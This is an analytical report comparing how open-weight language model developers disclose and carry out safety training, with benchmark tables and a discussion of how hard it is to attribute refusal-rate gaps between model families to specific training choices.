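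The table's gaps may not apply to these developers' newer models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two new base models, pretrained on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens, so V4 didn't begin from a chat model that already refused. DeepSeek says it also filtered mass-produced, automatically generated text out of its web data to avoid model collapse, a loss of quality that can occur when models train on other models' output. The filter may also have removed some of other companies' chatbot refusals from the web data, in which case V4's base models would have learned fewer refusals by accident than earlier ones did.

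Moonshot published a comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the removal of cyber-security material. Developers rarely publish the effect of a single training choice. DeepSeek has added to its external safeguards. In November 2026 it released a set of services for application developers, and its documentation lists "model safety" among them.

### Whether Western developers disclose more

The table gives little support for the common assumption that Western developers are more open about safety than Chinese ones. Three of the five developers in each group published safety results for their main models, and Alibaba published some for a single small model. Western developers disclose more about supervised data, and Chinese developers disclose more about rewards. With only five families in each group, one more report could change any of these counts.

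DeepSeek gives figures for its safety data and reward, from which readers can roughly estimate how much safety training DeepSeek-R1 received. OpenAI names its safety training method for gpt-oss but gives no amounts, so outsiders can't make the same estimate for that model.

OpenAI published its test results sooner, however, when it released gpt-oss. DeepSeek's first report on R1, released with the model in January 2025, mentioned a harmlessness reward but gave no amounts and included no dedicated safety evaluation. Both appeared in the revised version that *Nature* published in September 2025. DeepSeek had added details about its data and safety in response to reviewers' comments.

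Western developers differ from one another in what they disclose at least as much as developers in different regions do. Ai2 has released its data and checkpoints, while Mistral's report on Magistral doesn't discuss safety training. The type of organisation may matter more than the country. Ai2 is a non-profit that studies how models are trained, and NVIDIA earns most of its money from chips, so neither has as much to lose as OpenAI or Mistral from showing competitors its training data. This explanation is a guess based on a few organisations, but it fits the table better than a division between East and West.

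### How often Chinese developers publish test results

The largest count of safety disclosures so far covers only Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story, SemiAnalysis found the following:

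| Disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The 31 releases in the first row include the nine in the second, so results for the other 22 came out only after launch. The remaining 13 releases apparently had some safety disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

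These figures are much lower than the table of ten reports would suggest, where three of the five Chinese families have safety results for their main models. This is probably because the table covers prominent families, while SemiAnalysis counted every release. The nine companies average about 95 releases each, whereas DeepSeek's documentation site lists 15 new model versions from September 2024 to mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis therefore probably counted many sizes and variants separately, or some of the other companies release far more models than DeepSeek. A company that tests its flagship and then releases ten untested variants scores 9% on this measure. Counting only flagship models would probably give a higher share, but anyone who downloads one of the untested variants would still have no safety results for it.

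The count also goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT, when few developers anywhere published safety tests for language models. A count limited to 2026 would better show what these companies do now.

More importantly for explaining safety gaps, SemiAnalysis counted published test results, not descriptions of training, so its count doesn't measure how much companies reveal about their refusal examples or rewards. A company could describe its safety training in detail and add nothing to the 31. No one appears to have published a comparable count for Western developers, so we can't conclude from the 3.6% that Chinese companies disclose less than Western ones, whose many small variants might also lack published results.

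When a developer doesn't publish safety test results, outsiders can run their own tests, at least on open-weight models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public safety evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common attacks. The index also measures whether models answer harmless requests, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. Anyone with enough computing power can run tests like these on downloaded weights, but only the developer can reveal which safety examples it used in training.

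### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies across regions. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The overall score is a grade-point average in which an A is worth 4.0. Two areas are especially relevant here: information sharing, which covers what a company publishes and how it engages with governments, and current harms, which includes results from four sets of safety tests.

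| Company | Country | Overall grade | Overall score | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.01 | B- | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | D | C- |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | D- | D- |
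| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

One US, one Chinese and one European company failed, which supports the Future of Life Institute's conclusion that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". However, the top four companies are all American, and the five US companies average 1.78, compared with 0.74 for the three Chinese ones. The American lead comes mostly from companies whose best models are closed, so it may not apply to developers of open-weight models. The index doesn't grade Ai2, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Moonshot or MiniMax, which make half of the model families in the table of disclosures.

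The information-sharing grades don't measure disclosure of training methods, such as how many safety examples a developer used. Of the ten indicators, two concern the model itself: whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model in its own service) and a specification of how the model should behave. Five concern voluntary commitments, including whether the company answered the institute's survey. The other three cover incident reports, openness about extreme risks and lobbying on regulation. This is why OpenAI can receive a B- and DeepSeek a D-, even though DeepSeek has published more figures about the safety training of its open model.

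Developers that disclose more also don't always do better on safety tests. Meta has a better grade than Z.ai and Alibaba for information sharing but a worse one for current harms. The difference is only suggestive, because the current-harms grade covers privacy, watermarking and military use as well as refusal tests. But it fits the experts' comment that Alibaba's test results were stronger than they had expected.

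The institute criticised all three Chinese companies for not publishing a safety framework, a document that sets out how a company will assess and limit serious risks. DeepSeek has since published a summary of one. The policy, released on 3 December 2026, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

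The policy sorts unreleased models into three tiers in each risk area, as Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a Chinese-language report for the same outlet. The lowest tier is for models less capable than the best existing open-weight model, the middle tier for those that match or exceed it, and the top tier for those that match the best models available only through controlled services. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve releasing the weights of models in the upper two tiers.

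DeepSeek also commits to testing every model it plans to release openly, with the safeguards from its own service removed for the tests. The results would help researchers compare training methods, but Liu mentions only an internal record for top-tier releases and no promise to publish the results. The policy concerns testing and approval, so DeepSeek could comply fully without disclosing its safety data or rewards.

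### Why developers might stay silent

Developers rarely explain why they leave things out of their reports, so any account of their reasons is partly guesswork. For Chinese companies, one explanation is that domestic regulation has focused on content and doesn't require public disclosure. TC260-003, a Chinese technical standard from 2024, lists 31 risks for public AI services, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled responses must be acceptable. Services must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions they should decline, and no more than 5% of a third set they should answer.

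Companies submit their assessments to regulators and don't have to publish them. A Chinese developer may therefore have tested its service thoroughly, and trained the model to pass, without mentioning either in a technical report. But the tests would not necessarily reveal much about the weights, because the standard applies to the service. A company can meet it partly with external safeguards such as keyword filtering, for which the standard recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords.

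Companies may also disclose little because they treat safety as something to settle with the regulator rather than a research result to share. The Future of Life Institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to their regulatory environment and describes relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity". That criticism concerns preparation for extreme risks and may be too broad a description of the companies' ordinary safety work. Moonshot and Z.ai both described safety rewards and published test results without any apparent legal requirement to do so. Chinese regulation also cannot explain Mistral's silence.

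All developers have commercial reasons to keep their safety training examples secret. The examples are expensive to write and check, and they can show competitors how a company builds the rest of its training data. A company that had trained on a rival's outputs without permission would have another reason not to publish them. Developers may also worry that attackers could study the examples to find harmful requests that the training doesn't cover. This concern is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can already test attacks without limit or train the refusals away.

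Developers may also gain little from disclosing their safety training. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* places performance and openness near the top of the factors businesses consider when choosing a model, and neither depends on safety documentation. DeepSeek added safety details about R1 after journal reviewers asked questions, which suggests that modest pressure can be enough to prompt disclosure. Most technical reports on open models never go through journal review.

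### What can be inferred from silence

If a developer doesn't mention safety training, that is only weak evidence that it did none, unless nearly every developer that does such training reports it. Suppose eight of ten developers train their models for safety. If four of the eight report it, six developers don't mention it, and four of those six did the training. If seven of the eight report it, only one of the three that don't mention it did the training.

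Developers can disclose details of their safety training long after completing it. Anyone classifying DeepSeek-R1 in the spring of 2025 would have found no figures for its safety reward and no description of its filter. DeepSeek published figures that September, for training it had completed before January.

Testing can remain hidden in a similar way. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, evaluated 15 models in July 2025: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, which leaves two in other categories. Most of the results CAICT has reported from its various tests don't name the model, so they can't count as disclosures for specific releases.

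The models' behavior also shows that little can be inferred when a report doesn't mention safety training. Alibaba's main Qwen3 report doesn't describe refusal examples or a harmlessness reward for its general models, yet Yamaguchi and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B refused more readily than DeepSeek's two distilled models. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot study of models from 27 developers, MiniMax came close behind the two safest, although the report on MiniMax-M1 doesn't mention safety training. The pilot was small and may have tested a later MiniMax model. Still, models from both companies refuse some harmful requests, and they must have learned to do so from unreported safety examples, a teacher model's responses or refusals in the pretraining text.

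## Whether a gap between two families can be traced to a cause

Developers' reports alone contain too little information to identify the cause of a safety gap, so an explanation has to come from comparing models. How much a comparison can show depends on what differs between the models besides the suspected cause.

### Four kinds of comparison

The table starts with the weakest evidence about causes and ends with the strongest.

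| Comparison | Example | What differs between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Finished models from different families | Li and colleagues' ranking of 32 models | Pretraining, post-training, size and developer |
| Two finished models from one base | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | All of post-training |
| One model before and after each stage | Latif and colleagues' tests of OLMo 3 | Everything in one stage |
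| One model trained twice with a single change | Yong and Bach's two versions of s1.1-7B | One ingredient |

Comparing families can suggest a cause for a safety gap but can't test it. Li and colleagues point out that their three safest models all reason before answering, and take this as evidence that reasoning makes models safer. But DeepSeek's distilled models and Seed-OSS also reason, and they are among the least safe. The three safest models also share a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters process each token, so the ranking is equally good evidence that this design makes models safer.

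DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model, which narrows the search for a cause to post-training. Comparing a model before and after a single stage narrows it further, as Cho and colleagues did by testing each model against its own starting checkpoint. Even so, one stage can contain millions of examples of many kinds, so many possible causes remain.

Only retraining a model with a single change directly tests whether that change causes a difference in safety. When Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 safety examples, the improvement was so large that those examples were the only plausible cause.

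This design can also reveal causes that ordinary tests miss. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters and trained each on a different kind of text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on harmful requests with unsafe drafts and critiques of those drafts. All six then went through identical supervised fine-tuning, after which their refusal rates differed by about a point. Identical DPO on general preference pairs then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web-text copy and by 24.0 points in the safety-text copy.

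The safety text protected refusals only when it came last in pretraining. The effect almost disappeared when the safety text was only a few hundredths of a percent as long as the text before it, so 500 million tokens would probably make little difference to a model pretrained on trillions. But the experiment shows that two checkpoints with the same refusal rate can react differently to the same training.

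Retraining is expensive, so researchers usually do it with small models and short recipes. Li and colleagues rank much larger models trained with their developers' full recipes. The best evidence about causes therefore tends to come from models unlike those whose safety gaps researchers want to explain.

### OLMo 3, stage by stage

OLMo 3 comes closest to letting researchers trace a safety gap to its cause, because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released its checkpoints from every stage of training. Latif and colleagues tested twelve of them, all with 7 billion parameters and all descended from one base model. The Think branch, which writes out its reasoning, and the Instruct branch, which doesn't, each have a checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Five other models, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

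Each checkpoint answered 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the final answers. The table shows the percentage it judged unsafe.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
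| Think, after DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3 | 13.9 |
| RL-Zero, mixed tasks | 20.2 | 25.8 |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7 | 32.8 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1 | 39.2 |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7 | 59.3 |

By far the largest change in the two main branches came with supervised fine-tuning. No later stage moved either score by as much as 5 points. Some of the initial drop may come from the test format, because the base model received each request as plain text to continue, while the later checkpoints received it as a chat message.

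DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches. The increases on SORRY-Bench amount to only about 10 and 14 prompts and could be due to chance, since a second run of the Instruct checkpoint from before DPO scored 3.9% instead of 3.0%. The increases on AILuminate, of 4.1 and 4.4 points, are unlikely to be due to chance.

Ai2's way of choosing preference pairs may explain the increase in the Think branch. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's technical report, the preferred response always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. If the larger model complied with a harmful request and the smaller one refused, the pair would have taught OLMo to comply. Ai2 filtered the preferred responses by topic and for mentions of other developers, but doesn't mention filtering them for safety.

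Reinforcement learning then lowered the Think branch's unsafe rate on both benchmarks. It lowered the Instruct branch's rate on one and raised it slightly on the other. The reinforcement learning prompts covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category.

The RL-Zero models share a base model and had no safety training, but their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench range from 10.3% to 55.7% depending on the training task. Training on mathematics made little difference, lowering the base model's unsafe rate on one benchmark and raising it on the other by about the same amount. General training made the model much less safe. In the Think branch, Ai2 had a judge model score general chat answers for quality. If the general RL-Zero model had a similar reward, it may have learned that a full answer scores better than a refusal. The low rate after instruction-following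 training is harder to interpret, because an answer too poor to be useful also counts as safe.

### Why the difference between the branches has no single cause

The final Think model gave more unsafe answers than the final Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench (95% interval 1.2 to 6.2) and 5.6 on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). Latif and colleagues decline to attribute the gap to reasoning training because the branches also differ in their data and training objectives. Ai2's figures show how much they differ. The safety counts and shares in the table are calculated from Ai2's lists of datasets.

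| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Base model | Think, after SFT |
| Safety examples in SFT | 89,642 (4.0%) | 110,295 (about 5%) |
| Safety prompts in DPO | 11,881 (5.9%) | 26,671 (about 10%) |
| Prompts in reinforcement learning | 104,869 | 171,950 |

The first row undermines the simple explanation. Ai2 started the Instruct branch from the Think checkpoint, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also describes, so both branches learned from the same 2.3 million reasoning examples. The Instruct branch then had a second round of supervised training, for which Ai2 removed the reasoning from the examples and added another 110,000 safety examples. Its lower unsafe rate could come from the extra safety examples, the different preference pairs or not writing out its reasoning.

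The test conditions differed too. Latif and colleagues let the Think models write up to 12,000 tokens but stopped the Instruct models at 1,024, which gave the Instruct models less room to produce anything harmful. They also tested the Think models only with reasoning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, which studies variety in responses rather than safety, tested the same Think checkpoints both with reasoning and with an empty reasoning section, to separate the effect of writing out reasoning from the effect of the weights.

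Ai2 has done some of the retraining that would help trace a safety gap to its cause. It trained an intermediate Instruct model with and without a prior Think stage, and found that the Think stage raised the average over ten capability tests from 44.5 to 47.8. It also ran reinforcement learning with and without DPO beforehand. Either comparison could have isolated a stage's effect on safety, but the published results for both cover only capabilities.

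A stage's effect also depends on the test and the size of the model. On Ai2's own safety tests, where higher is safer, DPO slightly raised the scores of both 7B branches, from 65.8 to 67.7 for Think and from 89.5 to 89.9 for Instruct. At 32 billion parameters, it lowered the Instruct score from 92.1 to 88.9. Yet *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) found that DPO made the 32B model's refusals steadier. Including examples of an assistant helping with harmless requests in the prompt made the supervised checkpoint more willing to comply with a harmful one, but did not have this effect on the checkpoints after DPO and reinforcement learning.

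Ai2 also extended the 32B Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to as many as 2,300, using the same dataset. Its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although the dataset had no safety category. The general chat prompts may have included some harmful requests, because Ai2 took some of them from an older training set that contained safety examples. If so, the reward for general chat may have acted partly as a reward for harmlessness.

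### An attempt with gpt-oss and DeepSeek's distilled models

The gap between gpt-oss and DeepSeek's distilled models is a good test of whether a gap can be traced to a cause, because it is large and appears in more than one study. It is about 0.4 on Yamaguchi and colleagues' compliance scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The table lists the known differences between the two families and the closest measured effect for each.

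| Difference | gpt-oss | DeepSeek's distilled models | Closest measured effect | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | OpenAI's own, described only in general terms | Five base models and one chat model | None in isolation | – |
| Safety examples in SFT | Yes, amount unpublished | None documented | 48 points more safe responses | DeepSeek's distilled 7B model |
| Harmlessness reward | Yes, from a judge model | No reinforcement learning | 38 points more safe responses | Qwen3-4B, thinking on |
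| How the model learned to reason | Reinforcement learning | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | Imitation added 11 to 30 points more harm than reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Size | 20 and 120 billion parameters | 1.5 to 70 billion | 23 points between 7B and 32B | DeepSeek's distilled models |
| Pretraining data | Unpublished | Alibaba's and Meta's | 8 points less refusal lost in DPO | OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters |
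| Developer and release date | OpenAI, August 2025 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | None | – |

The gap can't be divided by adding up the effects. Safety examples, the harmlessness reward and size alone total 109 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale and far more than the gap itself, which is equivalent to about 40 points. The studies used different tests, but the main problem is that each measured its factor on a model that largely lacked the others. For example, once safety examples had made the distilled 7B model 93.3% safe, all the other changes together could have added at most 6.7 points.

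Some of the effects may not apply to this pair. Imitation made Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct more harmful by weakening its tendency to refuse, but most of DeepSeek's models had no such tendency to lose. The size effect is also doubtful because the distilled 7B and 32B models differ in more than size. Alibaba had specialized the 7B model's parent in mathematics, but not the 32B model's.

A more modest approach is to look for a single factor that could explain the gap. Safety examples are the best candidate, because researchers measured their effect on the distilled models themselves. Latif and colleagues cite a second experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, in which better examples of safety reasoning cut the distilled 7B model's average attack success rate from 63.3% to 6.7%. Two teams have therefore shown that suitable examples would have made DeepSeek's model much safer.

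DeepSeek-R1's shortcomings as a teacher look like a weaker explanation. Ai2 had DeepSeek-R1 write the answers to the Think branch's safety prompts, and after supervised fine-tuning the 7B Think model scored 65.8 on Ai2's safety tests, compared with 54.0 for DeepSeek's distilled 7B model. The comparison is rough because the two were trained from different base models, but it suggests that students can learn safer behaviour from DeepSeek-R1 if the developer asks it enough harmful questions.

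None of this explains gpt-oss's side of the gap. To show that gpt-oss is safer because of its safety examples, someone would have to train it without them and find that the resulting model was much less safe. It might not be, because the judge's reward could have produced similar refusals by itself, as the combined reward did for Qwen3-4B. Outsiders can't run that experiment. Khursheed and colleagues retrained gpt-oss-20b, but they started with the finished model, which had already been through all of OpenAI's safety training.

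The attempt therefore found something that would have closed most of the gap, at least on the tests used, but it did not find the gap's cause. It also does little to explain the Huawei ranking, which depends mostly on attacks that put words into the model's response. No published result appears to show how well a thousand safety examples would protect DeepSeek's models against those attacks.

### Shares that depend on the order of counting

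Even with every checkpoint and dataset available, a gap might not divide neatly among its causes. The experiment by Lu and colleagues shows why. The table gives the change in refusal rate from the checkpoint before DPO, where the two copies are treated as equal.

| Last text in pretraining | Without DPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0 | −32.2 |
| Safety text | 0 | −24.0 |

Suppose one developer uses web text and DPO, and another uses safety text and no DPO. The second developer's model has a refusal rate 32.2 points higher. If we start from the first developer's model and change the text before dropping DPO, the text accounts for 8.2 points of the gap and dropping DPO for the other 24.0. If we drop DPO before changing the text, dropping DPO accounts for all 32.2 points and the text for none. Both calculations are correct, so the text's share of the gap is about a quarter or zero,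 depending on the order of the changes.

In general, for two changes A and B,

interaction = score with both − score with A only − score with B only + score with neither

The shares are the same in either order only if the interaction is zero, and here it is −8.2 points. Averaging the two orders would give the text 4.1 points and DPO 28.1. This is a reasonable convention for dividing credit, but the averages don't show what would happen if either developer changed one thing.

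The problem grows quickly with the number of factors. Eight yes-or-no training choices can be considered in 40,320 orders, and testing every combination would require training 2⁸ = 256 models. Large interactions are also plausible in safety training, since STAR-1's examples helped DeepSeek's 7B model far more than IBM's Granite model.

### Thirteen families and too many factors

Researchers could instead look for statistical patterns across many families. The Huawei study covers 32 models, but models from the same family share most of their training recipe, so for this purpose the study has closer to thirteen independent cases.

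Suppose each of k training choices adds a fixed amount to a model's safety score. An analysis then has to estimate k effects and one baseline. If pairs of choices can also interact, the total is

number of unknowns = 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2

With four choices there are 11 unknowns, so thirteen families would leave almost no data for checking the estimates. With eight there are 37, and infinitely many sets of effects would fit the scores perfectly. Eight is a realistic number, since the starting checkpoint, safety examples, harmlessness reward, teacher, size, pretraining data, preference data and amount of reinforcement learning already add up to eight.

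Testing one factor at a time avoids this problem but creates another. If none of eight unrelated factors had any effect, the chance that at least one would still pass the usual 5% significance test is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

Many of the inputs are also missing, because most developers don't state how many safety examples they used. Adding more families would help only if their developers disclosed more and combined post-training choices in different ways. If every developer that uses a harmlessness reward also writes careful safety examples, comparing more families can't separate the effects of the two.

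### Investment as a common cause

Careful developers probably do tend to do several things well at once. If investment in safety drives many of the differences between families, as Li and colleagues suggest, it affects both the training choice a researcher is studying and the final score. In the simplest case,

difference in score = b × difference in the choice + c × difference in investment

Here b is the effect of the choice itself, and c is the combined effect of everything else that investment pays for. Suppose a developer that uses a harmlessness reward invests one unit more than a developer that doesn't, and its model scores 40 points higher. Comparing the two finished models shows only that b + c = 40, so the reward could account for all 40 points or none of them.

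Measuring investment directly would help, but companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, and the number of safety staff is weak evidence of what they did for a particular model. Comparing models from one developer partly avoids this problem. Ai2 produced its two OLMo 3 branches at about the same time, so a difference in its commitment to safety probably doesn't explain the gap between them. The approach works less well across model generations, because a developer's priorities can change. Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen's newer models are safer because the team became more committed to safety.

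When a single team retrains a model with and without safety examples, almost no other difference can explain a gap in safety between the two versions. Yong and Bach did this with s1.1-7B, and the version with safety examples didn't also receive a better reward model or an extra month of testing.

### The strongest case for attribution

Scientists sometimes establish causes without a perfect experiment. They concluded that smoking causes lung cancer partly because the effect was large, appeared in several kinds of study and had a plausible mechanism. One can make a similar case that explicit safety training, through examples or rewards, accounts for most of the very large gaps between families.

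A large effect helps because it limits what else could be responsible. If a single hidden factor adds a fixed amount to the score,

gap it can explain = effect of the factor × difference in how common it is

The share of models with a given factor can differ between two families by at most 100 percentage points, so a factor can explain a 40-point gap only if its own effect is at least 40 points. Many rival explanations have effects that are too small. Thinking mode changed the answers of Qwen3 models by at most about 9 points, and the last text in pretraining changed Lu and colleagues' results by about 8.

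But one rival explanation, the choice of reinforcement learning tasks, has a large enough effect. OLMo's RL-Zero models, which had no supervised safety training, differ by 45 points depending only on those tasks. The effect seems much smaller in models that have already learned to refuse, since reinforcement learning moved the two main OLMo branches by less than 5 points, but it could still matter for a model trained straight from its base. Several smaller factors could also add up to 40 points, and a general difference in investment would produce that kind of combination.

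Studies with several different designs also suggest that safety training makes models safer. Adding safety examples greatly reduced unsafe responses in s1.1-7B and in DeepSeek's distilled models, and a safety reward did the same for Qwen3-4B. OLMo improved most at the stage where Ai2 first added supervised safety examples, although that stage also taught the model to chat. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) applied the same safety data to checkpoints from different families. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, two of those checkpoints had attack success rates of 0.2% and 0.3% in English and refused no more than 3% of harmless requests. Enough of the right training can apparently make very different checkpoints almost equally safe.

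The pattern is weaker among finished models. DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 were both trained with rewards that took safety into account, but R1 was less safe than DeepSeek-V3, and GLM-4.5-Air ranked below an older Llama model. Qwen3-8B refused fairly readily without any documented safety training, and training it on SafeChain's safety data made it comply more often. The fact that a developer did some safety training is therefore a poor guide to how safe its model is.

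The mechanism is the least disputed part of the case, but it also makes a gap between two families hard to trace to one cause. Training examples, rewards and a cautious teacher model can each produce the same refusals, and once one of them has, the others add little.

For plain harmful requests, the evidence supports the claim that a lack of effective safety training can produce a gap as large as the one between gpt-oss and DeepSeek's distilled models. No other single factor measured so far explains that gap equally well. The evidence doesn't establish how much of gpt-oss's lead comes from its examples and how much from its judge. It is also little help in explaining gaps of 5 or 10 points, which could just as easily come from a different test, thinking mode or set of preference pairs.
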